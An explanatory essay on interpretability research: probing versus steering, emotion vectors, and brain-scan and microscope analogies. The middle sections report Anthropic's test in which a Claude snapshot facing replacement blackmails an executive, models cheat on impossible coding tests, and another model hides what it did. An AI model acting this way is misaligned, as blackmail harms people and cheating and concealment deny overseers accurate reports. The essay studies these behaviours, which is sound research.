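A single direction could be used both to read the format of an answer and to steer it. When asked for JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, the model always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. The researchers subtracted the output weights for the code marks from those for an opening brace and added the resulting direction in layers 20 to 25. The marks disappeared from every answer, and the answers to the simple sums in the test stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

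This is about as easy a case as one could choose, because the behaviour depends only on which of two symbols the model writes first, and the researchers made the direction from the output weights of those two symbols. Whether a model answers a question about Norlandia depends on much more than one symbol.

The paper tested whether the cosine between a detecting and a controlling direction predicts how easy a behaviour is to steer, and found that it does not. The cosine for format equals 1 only because the researchers used one direction for both jobs. When they built a separate format detector from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls format, even though format is easy to steer. The activation detector for invented things was also nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Llama 3.2-1B, another small open model, had a low cosine of 0.20 as well, yet it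 refused every question about invented things. Some information about what was real must have reached its refusals by a route that these directions did not capture.

### Which parts of a probe matter?

A single direction can also combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues took apart a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When they instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, the probe could still tell from the model's activations which statements were true, with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

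The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction lined up with the probe, and again by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

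Next, they removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists, which they call shared features, changed up to 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The 27% figure came from removing 54 shared features, while removing 16 changed 13% of answers. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap was even narrower, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

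A further comparison removed 16 features each time and repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for how much they actually contributed to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Most sensitive by the second ranking | 5.4% | 5.5% |
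| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features best aligned with the probe shifted its score three times as much as the shared features did, but changed only half as many answers. In the two-number model, the probe-aligned features would mostly correspond to the first number, which the probe reads but which does not affect the output.

The paper's title, however, overstates its results. Tiwari and colleagues also used the probe to select the features in the first row of the table, and those features changed more answers than any other group. They selected them by how strongly each feature was active as well as by where it pointed, whereas they chose the best-aligned features by direction alone. A feature can line up perfectly with the probe but matter little because it is rarely active. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect the model's behaviour,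 but the probe's geometry alone was not enough to find the important features.

Removing the shared features did not make the model honest either. It pushed the model towards answering "False" whether or not the statement was true. In a test with 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

### Where in the model researchers read and push

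The layer matters as well as the direction. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers of three models that process text, sound and images, using emotions as the test case. In every model, the layer where a probe read emotions best was at least seven layers from the layer where pushing worked best.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two across layers |
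|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Layer numbering starts at zero, so layer 27 is the Qwen model's last. Reading can work very well there because the model has finished most of its computation, but steering has no later layers to act through. Wang and colleagues also found that words for the target emotion jumped to the top of the model's list of likely next words at about layer 23. They argue that steering works best shortly before this point, when the representation is stable but the next word is not yet settled.

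Their headline figure, that steering in the right place is about 26 times as effective, is less reliable. It compares steering at four layers of the Qwen model with steering at layer 27 alone. When they steered at a single layer both times, layer 18 was about seven times as effective as layer 27. Both ratios divide by the effect at layer 27, which was only 0.02, no larger than that of a random direction, so a small change in that effect would greatly change both ratios.

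The last column of the table also weakens the contrast, because layers that were better for reading tended to be somewhat better for steering in all three models. None of the models met the researchers' first criterion for a separation, a correlation below 0.30. The evidence from MiniCPM is especially weak, because steering had no clear effect at four of its layers.

So far, reading information from a model has succeeded more often than using it to steer the model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* began with the hypothesis that its results would follow this pattern, but found that steering succeeded more often than reading. It tested function vectors on 12 tasks in each of six models, for a total of 72 combinations. A method counted as successful if it was right more than 10% of the time.

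| | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens did not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

One of the widest gaps appeared when the task was to name a country's capital. Steering the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B produced the right city up to 88% of the time, while the logit lens never found it in more than 5.6% of cases at any layer. Steering worked best in the early layers, between about the second and the eighth, and the logit lens found answers only near the end. According to the paper, this is because a function vector carries something like an instruction to name the capital, and there is no answer for the logit lens to find until later layers have turned that instruction into one.

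This result depends on the reading method. The logit lens can find only what the model's final output step could already turn into the right word. As the previous section described, a trained probe recovered the answer in half of the cases where researchers tried it. "Not decodable" in the title therefore means not decodable with the logit lens.

### How often do the two come apart?

Reading and steering both succeeded in 58 of those 72 combinations. This result helps balance the papers that set out to study a gap between the two, but it doesn't show how often both succeed in general, since it covers one kind of direction and uses a generous threshold for success.

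*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison that scores each method separately on detecting a concept and on steering towards it. It uses 500 sampled concepts for each task and two sizes of Gemma 2. For detection, a method has to tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, including difficult ones that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, another language model gives the steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

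Different methods did best at detection and steering. Methods that work on activations were best at detection, and a simple difference between average activations was among the top performers. None of them steered the model better than a prompt asking it to include the concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive with the best methods at either task.

Wu and colleagues also used a method they call ReFT-r1 to train a direction for both reading and steering, and it was competitive at both. A gap between reading and steering can therefore depend on how researchers obtain the direction. They train a probe only for reading, so there is no reason to expect its direction to be the best one for steering.

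Nearly all these experiments used open models with no more than 12 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and most of the papers are preprints. The choice of models is partly practical. Walsh and Barkett point out that outside researchers usually can't see or edit the activations of models available only through an online service. Model size could affect the results. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found almost the same angle between detection and refusal in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but the push that worked on the smaller model did not work on the larger one.

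## If pushing a representation changes behaviour, has a control been found?

When pushing a representation in some direction changes what a model writes, people often call the direction a dial, a knob or a lever. A knob on a well-made machine is a part that people normally use to run it. Turning the knob further gives more of the same effect and changes nothing else, and the knob works in every situation. A direction can steer a model without having any of these properties.

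In May 2024, Anthropic gave the public a vivid example of steering by briefly letting people talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers held one feature at a high level. That feature was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and the altered model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This showed that the feature could affect the output and that its label was roughly right, but not that the feature explains what the model writes about the bridge in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, cite the research behind the demonstration as an example of edits that can exceed a feature's typical level.

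### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's public post *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a more ambitious steering study. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each one. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and identified the pattern characteristic of each emotion. They call these patterns emotion vectors, and each is a direction in the sense used so far.

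Across a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. The researchers also varied the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user claims to have taken, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's answer and the "calm" vector became less active. Since only the number changed, the vectors must respond to more than emotional words. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, such as a character's emotions during a story, and don't record a lasting mood.

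In the blackmail test, which came from earlier research, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It was active again as the model wrote its response, and its activation rose sharply when the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. The activation returned to normal once the model went back to routine emails.

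Anthropic's researchers had so far found only a correlation between the "desperate" vector and blackmail. To test whether the vector was driving the behaviour, they steered an early, unreleased snapshot of the model, which blackmailed in 22% of runs by default. Pushing towards "desperate" raised the rate, and pushing towards "calm" lowered it. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) give the rate as 72% after a push towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and 0% after the opposite push. The released model rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

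The researchers found much the same with programming tasks that no legitimate solution could pass, such as summing a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once its cheat had passed the tests. Pushing the model towards "desperate" or away from "calm" made it cheat more often. With less "calm", it wrote outbursts in capital letters and celebrated when the tests passed. Cheating increased just as much with more "desperate", but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical, with no visible sign of emotion.

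"Driving this behavior" could mean that adding to the vector causes more blackmail, or that the vector caused the blackmail that occurred in 22% of runs without steering. The steering experiment directly shows only the first. Anthropic is careful about feelings, writing that "none of this tells us whether language models actually *feel* anything", but is less careful about what the representations do without steering. In places it claims that they "can" play a causal role, which fits the experiment well. However, it also concludes that the model apparently "uses" functional emotions, by which it means patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by these representations.

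A retelling can lose the distinction between a representation being active and its causing behaviour. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* describes a coding session in which the "desperate" vector became active when the model noticed that it had used much of its computing budget. According to the essay, this "prompted" the model to reason that it needed to be efficient. Anthropic's post uses the episode only to show when the vector is active, and no steering was involved, so the causal claim came from the essay.

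### Does more turning give more effect?

The emotion vector for "anger" breaks this rule. A moderate push increased blackmail, but under a strong push the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Someone who watched only the blackmail rate would see it fall and might think the model had become safer.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found that the effect of increasing steering strength depended on what they were trying to change. They steered thirteen open models at strengths from −5 to 5 while the models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. In Llama 8B, the summaries became steadily more positive as the strength increased. Focus on a chosen topic increased up to a strength of 2, then dropped at 5 as the text broke down. Toxic language hardly appeared until the strength reached 2, probably because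 safety training had suppressed it.

The quality of the summaries fell in all the models when the push was stronger than about 2 in either direction, though it fell less in larger models. The summaries first included invented facts that suited the push, especially when the target was sentiment, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. A summary with invented good news scores well on sentiment, so a user who checks only that score won't notice the problem.

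Within a limited range, however, the effect can be close to proportional to the strength of the push. For each direction, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed intact, then measured the effect at five strengths within it. The average effects departed only slightly from a straight line. "Dial" is a fair description of such a direction if the explanation also gives the range, which researchers have to find by experiment.

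### What else moves?

Ong and colleagues designed their study to answer this question. They defined 67 behaviours, such as taking the initiative, giving concise answers or admitting uncertainty, and built a direction for each in three open models. Between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They pushed along each of these directions and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

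In between a third and a half of the pairs tested, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other, which amounts to about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions shifted scores by only about 0.007. Some directions had far fewer side effects than others. In the smallest model, pushing towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while pushing towards detecting harmful intent changed only nine.

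These counts partly reflect overlapping names for one change. A single pattern, from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the effects, and we would expect an answer with more initiative to contain more explanation too. Yet about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed that pattern. The effects were also not always mutual, unlike those between two knobs with a simple mechanical link. Pushing the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but pushing it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

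Braun and colleagues' results were more reassuring. Steering for one property of a summary generally did not change the others, although steering towards toxicity also made the summaries more negative. But they measured only four properties, so they would have missed most of the side effects found in the larger study.

Side effects matter most when compared with those of the alternatives. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two sizes of Gemma 2. They scored how clearly each answer expressed a target concept and how much the method harmed fluency, general abilities and safety. Some ways of steering activations expressed the concept more clearly than a good prompt did, but all of these had more side effects overall. That ranking depends on how the researchers combined the different harms into one score.

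Steered answers that read badly also tend to be wrong. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), answers with coherence scores near 1 were correct 30 to 35% of the time, and answers with a score of 5 were correct 70 to 90% of the time. *Mind the Performance Gap* treats this as evidence that the same disruption damages both the text and the reasoning. But the correlation for individual answers is only about 0.3, and hard questions could lower both coherence and accuracy, so this evidence is weaker than the paper's wording suggests.

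### Does the setting work in every situation?

An average can hide many failures. Suppose a push raises a score by 10 points on 70 questions and lowers it by 10 points on another 30. The average change is (70 × 10 − 30 × 10)/100 = 4 points. If a report gives only this figure, the push looks weak but dependable, even though it had the opposite of the intended effect on 30% of the questions.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that in earlier work steering helped on average for many behaviours but had no effect or the reverse effect on some inputs. Braun tested steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering was more reliable when the individual examples used to build a direction pointed in similar directions, and when examples of the behaviour and of its opposite were well separated along the direction built from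 them. Braun therefore thinks steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

If that is right, methods that can follow a curve might do better. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives less reason for optimism, because it argues that steering depends intrinsically on the individual input. Either way, researchers need to test steering on new inputs. When Yang and colleagues gave their steered models prompts in languages other than English, the answers often expressed the target concept as well as before, but they were less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

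Sometimes a model also abandons the steered answer partway through. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while boosting an unrelated feature. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and gave a much better explanation, even though the feature was still being boosted. However, the new explanation contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

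Such successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of the large model's answers and in under 1% of each smaller model's. In 7,892 answers without steering, the models never restarted an answer. The researchers cannot tell whether this difference between models comes from size, design or training. They counted only corrections that the model announced in words.

Given an answer that had already gone off topic, the unsteered model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. The model therefore seems to start again mostly in response to the text already written, which makes it less likely that it detects the interference. The improvement after a restart is harder to explain, because having recent on-topic text to continue from accounted for only about half of it. A user can also make restarts more common without changing the activations. Adding an instruction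 to stop and get back on track raised the share of answers with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 31.7%.

### Pushing a car by hand

Even if pushing a representation changes behaviour smoothly, cleanly and on every input, it may not show how the model normally produces that behaviour. Pushing a car from behind can move it, but that shows only that the car can roll. Disconnecting the battery stops the car from starting, but the battery doesn't determine whether the car goes at 30 or 60 km/h. To explain the car's speed on an ordinary trip, we would have to show that pressing the accelerator as far as the driver normally does produces that speed.

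Researchers can draw three separate conclusions about a representation: that pushing it can produce the behaviour, that the behaviour depends on it, and that it explains the behaviour in ordinary use. Che and Li tested these separately with a feature in Gemma 2 2B that other researchers had linked to unfamiliar names. When they steered with it at the published strength, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unfamiliar people, films, cities and songs, up from 33%.

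They then set the feature at the name to a value near the top of its natural range, and the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still at the name, they set it to the value that the published steering had reached, higher than any in the unedited model, and the share rose by 12 points. The published method had also edited every later token of the prompt, which presumably explains much of the remaining difference.

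Next, they paired questions about familiar and unfamiliar things. The natural gap is the difference between the two groups in how often the model declines to answer. "Installation" copies the representation's value from an unfamiliar question into its familiar partner, and "removal" does the reverse.

installation share = (B after installing − B before) / natural gap

removal share = (B before removing − B after) / natural gap

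An installation share of 1 would mean the natural value alone reproduces the whole difference. The researchers ran the same tests on directions built from average activations, and on a set of 147 features that a very small model, Pythia-70M, uses to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". In the verb tests, B is the model's preference for the singular form.

| Representation | Installation share | Removal share |
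|---|---|---|
| Gemma, feature for unfamiliar names | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, direction from average activations | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direction from average activations | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-70M, features for singular and plural | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In Llama, installing the direction's natural value reproduced about 40 points of the natural 44.75-point gap, but removing the direction took away only about 3. So the direction can produce nearly the whole gap, but the behaviour hardly depends on it at that place in the model. Other parts of the model may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. When Che and Li disturbed an earlier layer and then restored only this direction, 26% of the lost behaviour came back, so removal alone may understate the direction's role. In Gemma, the behaviour depends more on the direction, but installing its natural value reproduces only about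 a quarter of the gap.

The verb features passed both tests, so an experiment on activations can identify something that a model uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives another example. The researchers trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the internal value of one state but left the written text alone. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit merely favoured one answer.

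The same researchers then tested function vectors, the task directions described earlier, on two tasks where steering worked well. One vector made a Qwen model turn verbs into the past tense, and the other made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vectors were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as long as the median difference in activations between a prompt with correct examples of the task and one with scrambled examples. Pushes of that median length had very little effect.

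Copying in the natural activations at that one layer also did almost nothing, so the result shows that successful steering didn't work by recreating the model's usual state at that layer, not that the model lacks a natural representation of the task. In the Qwen model, several other directions of the same length also had an effect. To detect this kind of result, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares each direction with others of the same length, including some built from shuffled labels.

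The car comparison is misleading in one respect, because a hand pushes the car from outside, while steering a model changes the same numbers that its later layers take as input. Steering may therefore work partly through the model's usual computation, and experiments are needed to determine how much.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment shows that a push towards desperation can produce blackmail, and the fall to 0% that Goldenberg and Gross report shows that a push can also prevent it. The fall doesn't quite show that blackmail needs the "desperate" representation, since a strong push towards "calm" might block it by another route, just as a person can hold back a slowly rolling car without switching off its engine. The vector also rose as the unsteered model decided to blackmail, and pushing it had a matching effect. Together, these findings make it plausible that the representation plays a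 causal role in the model's ordinary behaviour. A more direct test would copy the vector's value from a run with blackmail into a similar run without blackmail, and measure how much of the difference in behaviour appeared.

### Is "desperate" the right name?

Anthropic argues for describing models in psychological terms, despite what it calls a well-established taboo. A language model learns from human writing and then learns to play a character, so its developers should expect it to contain something that imitates human psychology. On this view, "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern that affects behaviour, and people who refuse to use such words may overlook those effects. The composed cheating is a good example, because nothing in the text would have warned a reader. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* extends this vocabulary to "psychiatric monitoring and intervention".

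Goldenberg and Gross accept that the vectors affect the output but think they represent concepts of emotions, not emotions that function as ours do. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They see none of this in the model, whose computation has the same structure for every token. Anthropic's finding that the vectors follow the text and not a lasting mood supports their point about duration. Their claim about attention is less secure, because how much the model draws on each earlier word depends on its activations, even though the sequence of operations is fixed. Pushing a vector could therefore change the model's attention, but the study they criticise was not designed to measure this. The Transmitter, which is sympathetic to the research, also suggests that a word other than "emotion" would prevent confusion, though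 it finds better options hard to find.

A more damaging criticism is that the dial may be mislabelled. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model may represent situations, such as having few options left or being watched, rather than emotions. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a method that starts from 171 emotion words will find directions that partly overlap with the model's representations of those situations. The paper concludes that steering would then work through a proxy. In the linear formula given earlier, a push along v has an effect whenever v overlaps with u, the direction that matters to the output, whatever v is called.

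Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, pushing the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and pushing it towards negative emotions made them less common. In another, however, desperation rose before the model cheated. Vectors for "paranoia", an emotional state, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model more careful. Peiris thinks a situation that calls for caution explains this better than a shared emotion.

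Some of Peiris's argument is less convincing. Peiris finds it odd that "satisfied" became active when the model presented an incorrect proof, but a person who wrongly believed they had finished a proof would also feel satisfied. The idea of situations is also flexible enough to fit almost any result after the fact.

Peiris proposes a test that could count against the emotional description. Anthropic's report uses sparse autoencoder features, but not emotion vectors, to analyse some episodes in which the model hid what it had done. If researchers ran the emotion vectors on those episodes and found recognisable emotions that rose and fell with the features for concealment, the emotional description would gain support. If the vectors stayed flat while those features were strongly active, the "desperate" dial would not capture whatever mattered most in those episodes, even though turning it can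 make a model blackmail someone.

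## What do brain scans, microscopes and lie detectors suggest that is not true?

The dispute over "desperate" was more about the name of a direction than the measurements. Names cause similar trouble in journalists' most common comparisons, which are to brain scans, microscopes and lie detectors. These comparisons present an interpretation, such as "the model is thinking about fraud", as if the instrument had recorded it. They don't directly suggest that a signal controls the model, because these instruments only observe.

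### Brain scans and parts that "light up"

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* compares Anthropic's tool for tracing a model's internal steps with imaging that shows which parts of a person's brain "light up" during different thoughts. Futurism, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, makes the same comparison with MRI scans. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hoped-for future scan that is near-perfect, runs all the time, and catches a model in the act of deceiving someone.

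Like neuroscientists using brain scans, interpretability researchers record activity in a system nobody designed part by part, and look for activity that goes with particular tasks. Josh Batson of Anthropic calls the work "a biological type of analysis", unlike mathematics or physics.

The brain scan analogy also invites a mistake that neuroscientists know well. In 2006, Russell Poldrack described reverse inference, or concluding from activity in a brain area that a particular mental process is taking place. Experiments usually start with the mental process and measure the activity. For example, researchers give people a language task and find that Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, becomes active. This shows that the area is often active during language tasks, but it may be active during many other tasks too.

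Poldrack used a database of imaging experiments to estimate how much an active Broca's area reveals. It was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that did not. If both kinds of task are equally common, the probability that an active Broca's area means language is

19 / (19 + 8.5) = 69%

The scan improves on guessing, which would be right half the time, but concluding from it that the task involved language still has nearly a one in three chance of being wrong. If only one task in ten involved language, the probability that this conclusion was right would fall to about 20%.

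The same applies to a feature that "lights up" in a model. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is most active, but the name may not fit the texts on which it is weakly active. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God". Closer inspection showed that such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Knowing only that the "God" feature lit up, we couldn't conclude that the text was about God, let alone that the model was thinking about God.

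In another respect, comparing interpretability to brain scans understates what researchers can do. An MRI scanner tracks changes in blood flow, and each point in its image averages over a great many neurons. Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a model exactly, run the same text again with one word changed, and edit any activation to see the effect.

In TIME's example, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and rhyming words such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Neuroscientists studying a human poet could rarely do more than observe this. In a model, researchers can replace the planned word and see whether the line changes, which it did when Anthropic tried this in the 2026 study described below. A reader who takes "brain scan" literally could dismiss such a result as another imprecise correlation.

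### Microscopes and the parts they show

TIME also calls Anthropic's tool a "microscope", which fits the idea that a network contains orderly parts that better instruments will reveal. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued for this idea in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata writes that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks".

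His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented this neuron as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to foxes' faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

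Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts responding to related cases, sometimes ones quite different from what it first responded to. One neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, while at OpenAI in 2023. Using current AI tools on a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he puts the share at roughly 90%, but he counts "neuron poles", apparently treating a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The essay calls this audit preliminary. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, thezvi warns, because the model and the unit of counting both changed.

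Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look like mixtures to him.

His other objection would hold even if every label were right. According to Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately silly example that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and even if both neurons in a pair are named correctly, we don't know from the names what later layers do when the two are active together. Most pairs probably do nothing special, and Cammarata also wants to study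 the connections between neurons, which would narrow the search. Still, naming 90% of the neurons doesn't explain 90% of the behaviour. If a behaviour depends on ten neurons and each name has an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten names will be right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The microscope analogy wrongly suggests that looking at part of a model is enough to understand what it does. Biologists can't tell from an image what an unfamiliar structure in a cell does. They have to remove or block it and find out what the cell can no longer do, which is the same reasoning as ablation in a model.

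These analogies also falsely suggest that the image is the object. The features researchers see when they use a sparse autoencoder come from a second network that approximates the model's activations. Astral Codex Ten notes that teams who mapped the same model this way reported different results. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, the usual overall scores were similar to those for trained networks. Some features of trained models clearly reflect what the model has learned, but a tidy picture alone doesn't prove that a feature does.

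Real microscopes have this problem too. For years, biologists described folded structures in bacteria called mesosomes, until they realised that the chemicals used to prepare samples for the electron microscope were creating the structures. A writer who wants to keep the comparison could mention that preparing a sample can add features that weren't there before.

### Reading a model's silent thoughts

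Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes for the public a small set of patterns in Claude that the company calls the J-space. Each pattern corresponds to a word. When a pattern is active, according to the post, Claude has that word "on its mind", whether or not it writes the word.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations h would alter the final layer's activations, at the current token and at all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 texts, which gives a grid of numbers called J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for a word is

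score = w·(Jh)

where w is the model's own output weights for that word. Sorting the scores gives a list of the words that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Like a linear probe, the J-lens multiplies a model's activations by fixed weights. A probe's weights are fitted to labelled examples, but the J-lens's weights come from how sensitive the model's output is to changes in the activations, averaged over many texts. The J-lens's directions are therefore more likely than a probe's to be ones the model uses to produce its output, though it may not use them in a particular text.

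The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" topped the list just before Claude answered "soccer". Anthropic acknowledges that the list could be "like a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it", which makes the same point as the speedometer comparison. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "Rugby" pattern is defined as one that tends to make the model write "rugby".

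In a harder test, the researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A pattern for "spider" became active partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They had chosen the "ant" pattern for its effect on the word "ant", not on the number 6, so later layers must have used it to find the number of legs. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

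### What happens without the J-space?

To find out what depends on these patterns, the researchers removed the most active ones at every point in the text. Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero, and its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller, intact model.

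This result supports the claim that the J-space carries silent reasoning. Edits to patterns outside the J-space affected reasoning much less, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that difficult tasks are more fragile and removing anything would damage them first.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes a test inspired by psychology experiments. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. They then removed the pattern for the implied country from the earlier layers of the J-space. Claude could still name France when asked to, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often. In those layers, Claude seems to use the pattern to avoid saying "France". If the pattern only made Claude more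 likely to say the word, removing it should have made the word easier to avoid.

One of the study's experiments also shows why a part that lights up during a task isn't necessarily causing it. "Spanish" is active in the J-space while Claude reads a passage in Spanish. When researchers swapped it for "French", Claude said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern affects some of Claude's answers about the language but not which language it writes in, although an observer who saw "Spanish" light up as Claude wrote Spanish would naturally assume that one caused the other.

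Anthropic published invited comments from outside experts as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda, a contributor, is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He considered whether "France" might affect an answer of "Paris" only because the two words' directions overlap. In the relevant layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate word worked much better than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation.

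Nanda's team also repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual tests worked, and swapping a reported word had a weak effect in the right direction. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model is less capable. On questions that need two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. For now, the evidence that silent reasoning passes through such patterns is considerably stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

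### What does "on its mind" add?

The J-lens measures which words a set of activations tends to make more likely. It can find only concepts that match a single token, so saying its list shows what is "on the model's mind" wrongly suggests, among other things, that the list includes everything the model is considering. For example, many models write twenty-two as two separate digits, so the J-lens would miss that number even though it may have its own representation.

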